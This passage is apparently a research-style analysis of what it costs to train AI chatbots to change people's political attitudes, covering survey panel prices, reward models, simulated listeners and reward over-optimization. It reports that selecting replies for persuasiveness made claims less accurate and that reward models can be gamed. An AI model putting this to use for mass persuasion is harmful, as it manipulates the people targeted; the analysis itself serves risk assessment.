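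Payments for failed screening tests add little to the cost. Prolific's *Finding the right participants* puts the minimum payment at $0.14 per person, which comes to $0.20 if the fee applies. *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (2023) reports that 76% of people who entered studies through recruitment platforms finished them. Even if the other 24% had all been paid for failing screening, that would add only about 6 cents per completed rating. Prolific doesn't charge for people who withdraw or run out of time, so dropouts are more of a statistical problem than a financial one.

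Running the chatbot is also cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 5 cents per conversation. That chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words, but the median was 757 in Chen and colleagues' later experiment with newer models.

Longer replies also take respondents longer to read, and the extra reading time costs more than generating the extra text. Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median time people take, so a researcher can't save money by underestimating how long the task will take. At $12 an hour plus the company fee, each extra minute costs 29 cents per respondent, or about $146,000 over 512,000 conversations. If training teaches the model to write longer replies, each rating will cost more as the run goes on.

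The table shows a low, a middle and a high case. In the low case, a university pays the minimum. In the high case, a company pays $15 an hour for 20 minutes, screens out one person for every one it accepts, and has three times the computing cost. That wage is slightly below the platform's 2023 average, according to Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*. Twenty minutes would suit the 2026 experiments, where the median conversation alone took 14.

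| Per respondent | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1.87 | $2.80 | $5.00 |
| Platform fee | $0.62 | $1.20 | $2.14 |
| Screening failures and computing | $0.11 | $0.11 | $0.35 |
| Price (*c*), rounded | $2.60 | $4.10 | $7.50 |

Chen and colleagues reported a cost of $2.39 per conversation on Prolific in 2025, including pay, fees and computing, which is a little below the low case.

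Other panels may be cheaper. CloudResearch has charged companies a 40% fee on its Connect panel since January 2025, according to *Changes to Connect Pricing*. It sets minimum pay at $7.50 an hour and gives $10 as the baseline for fast data collection. Fourteen minutes at $10 an hour would cost a company $3.27, 18% less than the $4.00 on Prolific. But the number of respondents needed grows with σ², so the saving disappears if σ is above about 16.6 points on the cheaper panel, compared with 15 on Prolific. Jordan and colleagues found much bigger differences in noise between Prolific and Lucid.

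### From a rating to a training run

| | Respondents | Low ($2.60) | Middle ($4.10) | High ($7.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point comparison | 1,766 | $4,600 | $7,200 | $13,200 |
| 1-point comparison | 7,060 | $18,400 | $28,900 | $53,000 |
| One update | 512 | $1,300 | $2,100 | $3,800 |
| 1,000 updates | 512,000 | $1.3 million | $2.1 million | $3.8 million |

The most expensive case costs about three times as much as the cheapest, but the spread between candidates (τ) affects the budget far more. A run that would need 10,000 conversations with perfect ratings needs about 100,000 with real ratings if τ is 5 points, 570,000 if τ is 2 and 2.3 million if τ is 1. At the middle price, those runs cost about $410,000, $2.3 million and $9.3 million. Since τ within a training batch is unknown, a developer could misestimate the total cost by a factor of ten even if they know the exact price per respondent.

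A first rating, which roughly halves the number of respondents a comparison needs, adds only about 29 cents to the price of each.

### Dividing respondents between arms

Equal-sized groups are the natural choice when every respondent costs the same. When respondents in one group cost more, the developer should make that group smaller, though not in proportion to the price.

Adding one person to an arm of *n* people reduces the variance of its mean by about σ²/*n*². The best division is the one at which another dollar buys the same reduction in either arm, which gives

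$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1}}$$

List and colleagues recommend this square-root rule to experimental economists. If the ratings in two arms are equally noisy but one arm costs four times as much per person, that arm should have half as many people as the other.

The rule often saves little. Suppose a developer compares a conversation with a 200-word message. Reading the message takes about a minute, so a respondent costs roughly $1.80 in the message arm and $4.10 in the conversation arm. The rule puts 1.5 times as many people in the message arm as in the conversation arm. At the precision needed for a 2-point comparison, this saves about $200 out of $5,200. The rule is more useful when the AI is compared with a paid human persuader. If a conversation with the human costs $40, the rule gives about three AI conversations for each human one, which saves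 21% compared with equal groups.

Sharing a baseline group saves more. Suppose a developer wants to test eight new versions of a model against the current one. Eight separate experiments would need 16 groups of 883 people and cost about $58,000 at the middle price. If all eight versions share one baseline group, the developer needs only nine groups and the cost falls to $33,000.

Making the baseline group larger also helps, because all eight comparisons use it. Its best size is √8, or about 2.8, times that of each other group. This requires about 600 people for each new version and 1,700 for the current one, at a total cost of roughly $26,500. (Correcting for multiple tests would raise all three totals.) But each new version then has fewer respondents, so comparisons among the new versions are less precise. With 600 people per new version, the developer has 80% power to detect a difference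 of 2.4 points between two of them, instead of 2 points.

### Waiting for people

Recruiting respondents takes time, whatever the developer's budget. Prolific reports recruiting more than 76,000 people for over 91,000 AI conversations in nine weeks (Denison, 2026, *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*). The company doesn't name its client, but the numbers match those of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

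At about 1,440 conversations a day, a 2-point comparison takes a little over a day and a 1-point comparison takes five. A batch of 512 takes eight or nine hours, and 1,000 such batches take almost a year. Dividing the same conversations into fewer, larger batches wouldn't shorten the run, because the number of respondents stays the same.

The nine weeks may not be the fastest possible pace, since the researchers needed time to design and check each study. But recruitment seems to have been a constraint. Prolific advertised the study, sent targeted messages and admitted people from its waiting list to find enough participants in the UK. This was part of a managed service. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* lists the price as depending on the project, so a long training run might cost more than the standard fees suggest.

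Small batches still involve a wait. Prolific's *What are the advantages and limitations of an online sample?* reports a median of 2 to 2.5 hours to fill a study of about 100 people. It also reports that many places go to whoever is online when a study opens, and that a Monday morning attracts different people from a Monday evening. In 2022, 30,000 to 40,000 fewer participants were active on weekend days than in midweek. Random assignment keeps the comparison within each batch fair, but successive updates would adapt the model to somewhat different audiences.

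A sample that resembles the national population takes much longer to collect. Prolific expects it to take two to four days, so 1,000 updates run one after another, each with its own representative sample, would take between five and a half and eleven years. Prolific also caps its standard representative sample at 5,000 people in the UK and 4,500 in the US, which is too few for a 1-point comparison, and advises against splitting a larger sample into several studies to get around the limit.

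### Running out of new people

Prolific's *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* puts the worldwide panel at more than 300,000 people. Chen and colleagues counted about 110,000 active users in the US in 2025. If a developer never invited the same person twice, batches of 512 would use up the US users after 215 updates, even if all of them took part.

A run of 512,000 conversations therefore has to reuse people. If a fifth of the US panel took part, each person would have about 23 conversations. The developer could give them a new policy each time, since the 2025 experiments drew on about 700 issues. But by the twentieth conversation, a respondent knows that the chatbot is going to argue and that the same questions will follow. The model would be learning to persuade experienced, paid respondents, and its gains might not carry over to other people.

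Using several panels would help, but Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years a common source of survey respondents, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to a notice on its *Pricing* page.

Advertising reaches far more people, but few of them respond. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. Without payment to participants, each conversation cost $3.68 in advertising and computing. When they offered $1 for taking part, the cost fell to $2.64. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, getting 512,000 such conversations would require showing the ad to about 58 million people. These prices don't include surveys before and after the conversation, which would add to the cost, and some of the people who clicked would probably drop out.

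### Compared with other kinds of reward

Machine-checked rewards are much cheaper. Lambert calls the training recipe for DeepSeek's R1 the clearest documented one for a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained an early version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours. If one processor rents for $2 an hour, that comes to about $203,000.

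Even without its training compute, the middle case for 1,000 persuasion updates costs about ten times as much as DeepSeek's run. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two runs differ in length and model size. The difference in time is clearer. DeepSeek finished in just over eight days and could have finished sooner with more processors, whereas a persuasion run at the pace of the 2025 experiments would take most of a year.

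Ordinary preference labels, in which a person reads two replies and picks the better one, fall in between. Companies seldom publish what they pay for them, but the panel's prices allow an estimate. If a choice takes two minutes at $12 an hour, it costs a company about 57 cents, so one attitude rating costs as much as seven preference labels. Specialist labelers, such as doctors or programmers, would narrow the gap. The same labeler can also judge many pairs of replies, because judging one doesn't make them unsuitable for the next.

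Chen and colleagues warn against saving money by asking labelers which of two arguments is more persuasive. Citing earlier research, they point out that how persuasive people think a message is rarely correlates with how much it changes attitudes. They criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgments when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model.

A university department, a political campaign or a small company can afford the few thousand dollars it takes to find out which of two persuaders is better when they differ by 2 points. Philanthropic grants paid for both sets of experiments by Chen and colleagues. Governments already pay for much larger samples. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) presents findings from nearly 100,000 people studied by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At the prices above, that many respondents would cost between $260,000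 and $750,000.

A full training run costs too much for most research groups and campaigns, but a large AI company, a government or a very rich individual could afford one. They would probably find it harder to recruit enough respondents than to pay for the run. Any of them could reduce both the cost and the number of respondents needed by training a reward model on fewer measurements.

### The price of a persuaded voter

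A campaign planning to use a persuasive chatbot would also care about the cost of winning over one voter. Chen and colleagues estimated this in 2025 by dividing the price of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person. In their first experiment, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher after five weeks, or one additional supporter for every 20 conversations. At $2.39 per conversation on Prolific, each additional supporter cost $48. With people recruited through Meta ads, the cost was $53 or $74, depending on whether the researchers offered payment.

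For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with video advertising costs $100. A view costs about 5 cents, and in their survey, a video had the same lasting effect as the chatbot. But people pay less attention to ads outside a survey, so the researchers assumed that an ad would have only 1% of that effect there, or one additional supporter for every 2,000 views.

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends heavily on that 1%, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts surveyed. The median answer was 14%, and at that rate a video ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers also applied no discount to the chatbot, though they acknowledged that people on Prolific engaged with it more than people who came through Meta. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their answer about college tuition, and that change may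 never affect their vote.

Newer models could change the comparison. In Chen and colleagues' later experiments, conversations raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points immediately afterwards. If the lasting effect has grown in proportion, the $48 falls to about $31. Measuring persuasion doesn't get cheaper in the same way, and may get more expensive, because stronger persuasion makes ratings noisier.

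## Predicting attitude change instead of measuring it

With a reward model, a developer pays most respondents at the start, to collect one large set of ratings. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations. At the middle price of $4.10, that many ratings would cost about $231,000, though the real price per conversation was probably lower because nearly everyone in that experiment had two conversations. In their next two experiments, the reward model must have scored roughly 2.3 million candidate replies. The survey data would therefore cost about 10 cents per reply, and every further reply scored lowers the average.

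### Learning from ratings too noisy to rank two texts

One person's rating gives almost no information about which of two texts is better. A reward model can still learn from such ratings, because it fits patterns that many texts share instead of estimating each text separately.

Suppose half of the 56,283 conversations open with a statistic and half don't. With a residual standard deviation (σ) of 15 points, the difference between the two halves' mean ratings has a standard error of

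$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{56{,}283}} \approx 0.13 \text{ points}$$

An advantage of 0.4 points would show up clearly, even though nobody could say which of any two conversations was the better one.

Real texts differ in many ways at once, and with a fixed amount of data, predictions get less accurate as the number of patterns to learn grows. In ordinary regression with *p* independent patterns, the typical error of a prediction is about σ√(*p*/*N*). For 100 patterns that is 0.6 points, and for 1,000 it is 2 points, as large as the spread between candidates (τ) assumed in most of the examples above. A language model already represents much about how texts differ, which probably reduces the number of patterns it has to learn from ratings, though nobody knows by how much.

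More data doesn't fix misleading patterns. For example, chatbots tend to answer friendly people in a friendly way, and friendly people may be easier to persuade. A reward model trained on those conversations could give friendly replies high scores for attitude change that happened because the listener was easy to persuade.

### Choosing among 12 or 20 replies

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned to predict from the conversation so far how persuasive it would be. At each turn the persuader wrote several candidate replies, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the software sent the respondent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model was used to select replies during the conversation, not for reinforcement learning, so the persuader could have written any of the chosen replies without it.

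The table gives the gain over the same models without a reward model. The last column divides the $231,000 by the gain.

| Persuaders | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval | Data cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, second experiment | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 | $99,000 |
| Developer-trained models, third experiment | 0.80 | 0.33 to 1.26 | $290,000 |
| Developer-trained models, second experiment | −0.08 | −1.05 to 0.88 | No detectable gain |

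"Developer-trained" refers to commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already extensively post-trained. The two results for these models don't really conflict, because the second experiment had only about 4,000 conversations for this comparison, too few to rule out a gain of 0.80 points. Pooling the two results gives a gain of 0.63 points.

As a possible reason for the smaller gain, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models give more consistent answers, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from. The arithmetic of selection supports the idea. If the true effects of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ_r, and predictions correlate with them at ρ, choosing the best of *k* replies gains on average

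$$c_k\,\rho\,\tau_r$$

where *c* is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. If a model's replies are all equally persuasive, τ_r is zero and even a perfect predictor gains nothing. Extra candidates help little, since going from 12 to 20 adds only 15%.

One detail also counts against the obvious alternative, that the reward model was simply unfamiliar with these models' writing. Most of its training conversations came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, yet that version gained only 0.27 points in the third experiment, the least of the four models tested. GPT-4.5 gained the most, 1.27. (The differences between individual models are within the margin of error.)

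For the open models, a gain of 2.32 points over about seven turns is 0.33 points per turn, if the gains are additive. That makes ρτ_r about 0.2 points. So either single replies differed very little in persuasiveness, or the reward model could predict only a small part of the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues think their gain is a lower bound, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, and choosing across prompts would offer more variety. Selection also raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. They infer that people with little computing power could build strong persuaders. But the small model did not reach 9.0 points alone, because the system also used a fine-tuned GPT-4o as its judge.

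The $231,000 data set also looks expensive compared with testing eight prompts on 670 people each, which would cost about $22,000. The information prompt gained 2.3 points over the basic one. But the reward model's gain came on top of whatever prompt was in use, and one set of ratings served seven models, counting the two versions of GPT-4o separately.

### The cost in accuracy

Among the open models, selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of these models' claims were already inaccurate, so inaccurate claims became nearly a tenth more common. Selection raised persuasiveness less in the developer-trained models, and any fall in their accuracy was too small to detect. Imitation training on persuasive dialogues raised accuracy by 4.89 points but hardly increased persuasion.

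The reward model wasn't trained to favor true claims. It predicted ratings, and respondents rarely check facts during a nine-minute chat. But false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make information up, inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion didn't increase (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, within the margin of error). They lean toward seeing inaccuracy as a by-product rather than the reason people were persuaded.

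Selection also added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. At the rate across rhetorical strategies of 0.3 points of persuasion per claim, the extra claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so most of it must have come from something else in the replies.

### A language model as the listener

A developer can skip even the initial survey by having a second language model play the respondent. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a persuader this way with reinforcement learning. The listener was a model with fixed parameters that chose among seven stances on a claim, and the reward was how far its stance moved in the persuader's favor. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger ones. The improvement carried over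 to listeners built on other language models.

It is unknown whether this would carry over to people. In Cheng and You's human study, 45 people read 149 transcripts, judged the simulated listener's decisions, and found its belief changes reasonable in direction and size. However, the persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, not the newly trained model, and nobody measured the readers' own attitudes. A simulated listener can seem reasonable while responding to a persuader's tricks in ways that people wouldn't.

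Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with people more directly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked human participants for a rating after every message from an AI persuader, not just at the start and end. The participants fell into two groups of similar size: those whose ratings barely changed, and those whose ratings moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

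The researchers then built a listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with explicit rules for how evidence for one changes the others. A language model translated each message into evidence and wrote the listener's replies. Another language model scored conversations from 0 to 100 for how human the listener seemed:

| Listener | Human-likeness |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 |
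| Real people | 80.0 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 |
| Language model told about the network | 64.2 |

The judge was itself a language model, so the network's slightly higher score than real people is best read as a tie. The choice of listener also changed how good a persuader looked, which is more worrying for training. The plain language model moved toward a deliberately naive persuader (a score of +0.076), while the Bayesian listener moved slightly away (−0.069). The ranking of leading models also depended on the listener. A developer who trained against the plain listener would reward some arguments because they work on language models.

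One remedy is to train against several kinds of listener. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took equations from psychology and economics that describe how people revise beliefs. A cautious person, for example, might move only part of the way to the belief that the evidence supports:

$$\text{new belief} = \chi \times \text{old belief} + (1-\chi)\times\text{belief supported by the evidence}$$

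If χ (chi) were 0.5, someone at 40 who should rationally move to 60 would stop at 50. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to follow such equations as listeners in persuasion games based on old London criminal trials. The training reduced the models' belief error by 26.5% on versions of the equations they hadn't been trained on. Persuaders trained against a mixture of these listeners changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than those trained only against perfectly rational listeners, even when the final listener was GPT-5-mini.

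The 26.5% measures how closely the models followed the equations, not how closely they matched people, and GPT-5-mini is itself a language model. The experiment therefore supports using varied simulated listeners to guard against overfitting to one of them, but it doesn't show whether the persuaders got better at changing human minds.

### How many respondents a simulator is worth

Researchers have tested simulated respondents most often in ordinary survey experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) collects examples of how researchers check such simulations. In one example, GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 experiments, and its predictions correlated with the real effects at about 0.85 to 0.94.

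That sounds good enough to train on, but the experiments covered very different subjects, and big differences are easier to predict than small ones. Let *e* be the typical error of a prediction. If errors are unrelated to the true effects, the correlation between prediction and truth is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+e^2}}$$

Suppose true effects across the experiments had a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 would then imply an *e* of 3.1 points. With the same *e*, the correlation would fall to 0.54 among candidates whose true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, and to 0.31 if the standard deviation were 1 point.

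*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) measures a simulator by the number of people it can stand in for. A rough version for persuasion compares *e* with the standard error of a mean rating, σ/√*n*. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{e^2} = \frac{225}{9.6} \approx 23$$

So this simulator would be as good as surveying 23 respondents per candidate, which would cost about $96. It would put two candidates that differ by 2 points in the right order 68% of the time, compared with 54% for one respondent each. That makes it a useful and almost free way to screen out weak candidates. But running the simulation a thousand times wouldn't remove an error that the model makes every time, whereas surveying a thousand respondents would shrink the standard error to half a point.

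Other studies suggest that the errors could be large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that simulated participants could reproduce the presence and direction of an effect, but some models exaggerated or distorted its size. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that realistic-looking answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of an effect. In its cross-national experiments on climate attitudes, errors varied widely between messages. For some messages the simulated effect had the opposite sign to the real one, so a persuader trained on those predictions would learn to avoid an argument that works.

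### Combining a few answers with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use predictions without trusting them. The developer measures *n* people, predicts the ratings of a much larger group of *N* people, and uses the measured group to correct the predictions:

$$\hat\mu = \bar f_N + \left(\bar Y_n - \bar f_n\right)$$

The first term is the mean prediction for the larger group, and the second is the measured people's mean rating minus the mean prediction for them. If the predictions for 10,000 people average 58, but are on average 3 points too high for the 200 people who were also surveyed, the estimate is 55. A predictor that is consistently too high does not bias the estimate, because the second term subtracts the excess.

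The gain comes from a smaller spread. If *N* is large, the variance of the estimate depends on how much the prediction errors vary, not on how much the ratings vary. When the predictions explain a share *R*² of the variance in ratings and are on the right scale, *n* respondents give the precision of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

Predictions with an *R*² of 0.1 add as much precision as 11% more respondents, and those with an *R*² of 0.4 add as much as 67% more. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys, with census data as the larger group. Predictors trained on survey data added as much precision as 7 to 12% more respondents. Language models also helped, but less.

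Subtracting poor predictions from the real ratings can be worse than using no predictions. If predictions vary as much as the real ratings and correlate with them at 0.3, subtracting them raises the variance by 40%. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the break-even point is a correlation of 0.5. The paper adjusts for the prediction in a regression instead of subtracting it in full, exactly as with a first rating. The variance then falls by ρ², here 9%, and in large samples a useless prediction does no harm. The paper tests this on survey experiments, an email marketing test and an experiment on a large technology platform, and describes the gains as "real if modest". *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) reports reductions of up to 20% in the sample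 needed.

For a persuasion reward, even these savings may be optimistic. A first rating already removes about half the variance, and a prediction can reduce only the variance that remains. If the prediction explained 10% of that, a 2-point comparison would need 795 people per arm instead of 883, saving about $720 out of $7,200.

Another limit is that the method reduces the number of respondents needed only if the predictor can identify which people will give higher ratings. A reward model that judges texts perfectly but uses no information about readers gives everyone in an arm the same prediction. The estimate adds this prediction once and subtracts it once, so the prediction cancels out and leaves the plain average of the ratings. To benefit from the reward model's judgment of the text, a developer has to trust that judgment to some degree and accept the resulting bias.

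Testing many candidates at once partly helps, because a developer can learn from some candidates how the predictor tends to go wrong on others. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove that in large samples this improves on adjusting each comparison separately only if the relationship between predictions and real answers is curved. Separate adjustment already corrects for a predictor that is too high everywhere or stretches every difference by the same factor. Learning across candidates would help with a reward model that predicts well for ordinary texts but levels off among the best ones.

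### Why predictions get worse during training

Selecting from 12 replies keeps a persuader close to the text its reward model learned from. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because each update moves the persuader toward whatever scores highest. After enough updates, it may write things that no respondent in the original survey saw.

In the 2025 experiments, the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation ranged from about 1 to 22, depending on the prompt. A reward model that learned the 0.3-point increase in attitude change per claim as a linear relationship would predict about 23 points more attitude change from a conversation with 100 claims than from one with 22. People would probably stop reading, but the original data contain almost no conversations with that many claims, so training on them would not correct the prediction.

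Training also favors text that the reward model overrates, just as picking the top scorer among measured candidates favors lucky ones. Luck in measurement changes with each new sample of respondents, but a reward model overrates the same kind of text every time, so the model being trained can learn to produce it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

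The result is usually called over-optimization, meaning that the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a score based on surface features such as length. Over about 15,000 scored answers, that score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A developer who watched only the score would have seen steady progress. The score was crude by design, so a reward model fitted to human ratings should stay accurate for longer.

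Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the true gain can't exceed

$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *p* is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. *K* measures how far the trained model has moved from the original (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two). At first, moving further brings more gain. Once *K* passes the logarithm, the data have nothing more to offer, and going on risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Choosing the best of 12 replies corresponds to a *K* of at most about 1.6 per reply, which is a small step.

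Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly as data is added. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by 11% if *p* is 1, or 20% if *p* is 0.01. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a large reward model replaced the human judges, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results.

Noisy labels can lower the gain a developer reaches, though they don't change the shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues describe noise by how large the difference between two responses must be before the better one usually wins. If the better of two messages wins only 54% of the time when it leads by 2 points, the noise level is about six times the spread between messages. The gain from survey-based labels would therefore probably fall well short of the limit.

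### What human checks add to the bill

The standard remedy is to collect new ratings on what the model now writes and train the reward model again. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cheaper partial fix that reuses the old ratings but gives more weight to texts the current model is likely to write. Doing this every few updates clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't help with texts that are missing from the old data.

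Suppose a developer makes 1,000 updates with a reward model and stops after every 100 to compare the current persuader with the original one, using 883 people per arm. After each check, respondents also have 5,000 new conversations with the current model, to retrain the reward model. (The 5,000 is a guess. No published persuasion experiment shows how many are enough.)

| Item | Conversations | Cost at $4.10 |
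|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 56,283 | $231,000 |
| Ten checks | 17,660 | $72,000 |
| New ratings for retraining | 50,000 | $205,000 |
| Total | 123,943 | $508,000 |

That is about a quarter of the $2.1 million it would cost to rate all 512,000 conversations in the run. At the pace of the 2025 experiments, recruiting would take about three months instead of almost a year.

Skipping the checks would save only $72,000 and would remove the only part of the plan that can reveal over-optimization. Each check has a standard error of 0.7 points, so if the reward model predicts that the persuader has improved by 6 points and respondents show an improvement of 1, the developer knows to stop. A stall between two neighboring checks is much harder to see, because the expected progress over 100 updates may be only half a point. Each check should therefore compare the current persuader with the original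 model, so that the gap between predicted and measured improvement can accumulate. These checks cannot detect errors that the ratings share with the predictor, such as those caused by respondents agreeing with the chatbot out of politeness.

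## What the ends of the rating scale do to the score

Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 has only 5 points of headroom, so even a very good argument can't raise the rating by more than that. If many people start at or near the top, the scale misses much of any further persuasion, which researchers call a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, and it would affect someone arguing against an unpopular policy. A reward based on attitude change therefore depends partly on people's starting ratings.

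### How clipping shrinks a gain

Suppose people's underlying attitudes toward a policy follow a bell curve with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, and the survey records any attitude above 100 as 100. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) defines ceiling effects with the same clipping rule. If a persuader raises everyone's attitude by 5 points, the mean rating rises by only about 4.0. If the underlying mean starts at 95 instead, the same change raises the mean rating by about 2.8.

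For an underlying mean μ and standard deviation σ_u, the mean recorded rating is

$$\mu - \sigma_u\left[\varphi(a) - a\,(1-\Phi(a))\right], \qquad a = \frac{100-\mu}{\sigma_u}$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *a* and Φ is the share of the curve below *a*. The subtracted part is the average amount that clipping removes. At a mean of 85 it is 15 × (0.242 − 0.159), or about 1.25 points. At a mean of 90 it is 2.27 points, so about 1 of the 5 points gained disappears.

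Clipping also reduces the spread of the ratings, because everyone above the limit gets the same score. The last column of the table shows how many people each arm needs to detect the gain with 80% power without using a first rating.

| Underlying mean | Recorded gain | Share of people at 100 | Recorded standard deviation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 55 | 5.0 | about 0% | 15 | 141 |
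| 85 → 90 | 4.0 | 16% → 25% | 13.0 → 11.8 | 153 |
| 95 → 100 | 2.8 | 37% → 50% | 10.4 → 8.8 | 181 |

In the last row, the survey misses 43% of the gain. Detecting the rest would take about 440 people per arm if the ratings had stayed as spread out as before. It takes only 181 because the spread shrinks too.

In *Under my umbrella*, Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025) show how the mean rating limits the standard deviation. On a 0 to 100 scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 when the mean is 50, but only about 22 when the mean is 95. In their example, two groups with 192 people in total differ by half a step on a seven-point scale. Power is at least about 80% if the means are next to the top of the scale, but could be below 25% if they are in the middle. The example holds the recorded difference constant, whereas clipping also reduces it, so this result doesn't make popular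 policies a good place to test persuaders.

### What clipping does during training

Clipping at the top of the scale shrinks the measured differences between persuaders, which can matter more than the loss of statistical power because training compares rewards in points. Suppose one persuader raises the underlying mean from 85 to 95 and another raises it from 85 to 97. The second is better by 2 points, but the recorded difference is only 1.2. Clipping increases as persuaders improve, so a developer could see scores level off while the model is still improving.

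Clipping can reverse the ranking of two messages. Suppose one message leaves attitudes with a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 25, because some people love it and others dislike it, while another leaves them with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. After clipping, the recorded means are 85.5 and 89.2, so the first message scores almost 4 points lower even though its true mean is 2 points higher. This could happen in practice, since strong persuasion spreads ratings out.

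Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that similar reversals can occur when researchers treat ordered answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", as ordinary numbers. They surveyed articles in three psychology journals, and every article that analyzed such answers treated them this way.

All these examples assume that support can be stronger than a rating of 100 can show. Wang and Li distinguish a ceiling, where the top score represents a range of higher values, from a score that is the highest possible value. A person who answers 100 might support a policy as much as anyone can, in which case the rating is correct. But two people who answer 100 could also differ in how easily a counterargument would move them, and if a conversation strengthened the view of the one more easily moved, the rating would stay at 100.

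### Larger effects among opponents

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. A ceiling on the rating scale would produce a gap in this direction, since people who start out opposed have the most room to move up.

The researchers had tried to avoid the problem in their first experiment by choosing ten policies from YouGov polls that had moderate public support, so that ratings could move either way. Several of the policies included a stated drawback, such as reaching net zero emissions even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. But the 9.4 and 15.2 apparently come from the later, much larger set of issues, which the researchers didn't select for moderate support.

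Clipping probably explains only part of the gap. If between a third and a half of respondents were initial opponents, the rest must have gained only about 4 to 6 points on average. Suppose the true effect was 15.2 points for everyone, and final attitudes varied around their expected values with a standard deviation of 15 points after persuasion and 10 without it. After clipping, someone who started at 75 would still show an effect of about 13 points, and someone who started at 90 about 7. Clipping alone could explain the gap only if most non-opponents started above 90, which is unlikely for a politically balanced set of issues.

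Results from the most persuasive conditions also suggest that the ceiling is not the main reason the effect is larger among opponents. The effect in those conditions was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among opponents. The figure for opponents is about 1.6 times the overall one, as in the earlier comparison. If the ceiling were the main cause, this ratio should grow with stronger persuasion, because more supporters would reach 100. This evidence is rough because the estimates for the most persuasive conditions come from only 500 conversations.

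Opponents may also differ from supporters in ways unrelated to the scale. Supporters have probably heard many of the arguments for their side already, so a chatbot can give them fewer new ones.

Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.9 and the same spread, people who start 30 points below the average will be about 27 points below it the second time, a gain of about 3 points even if they heard no argument.

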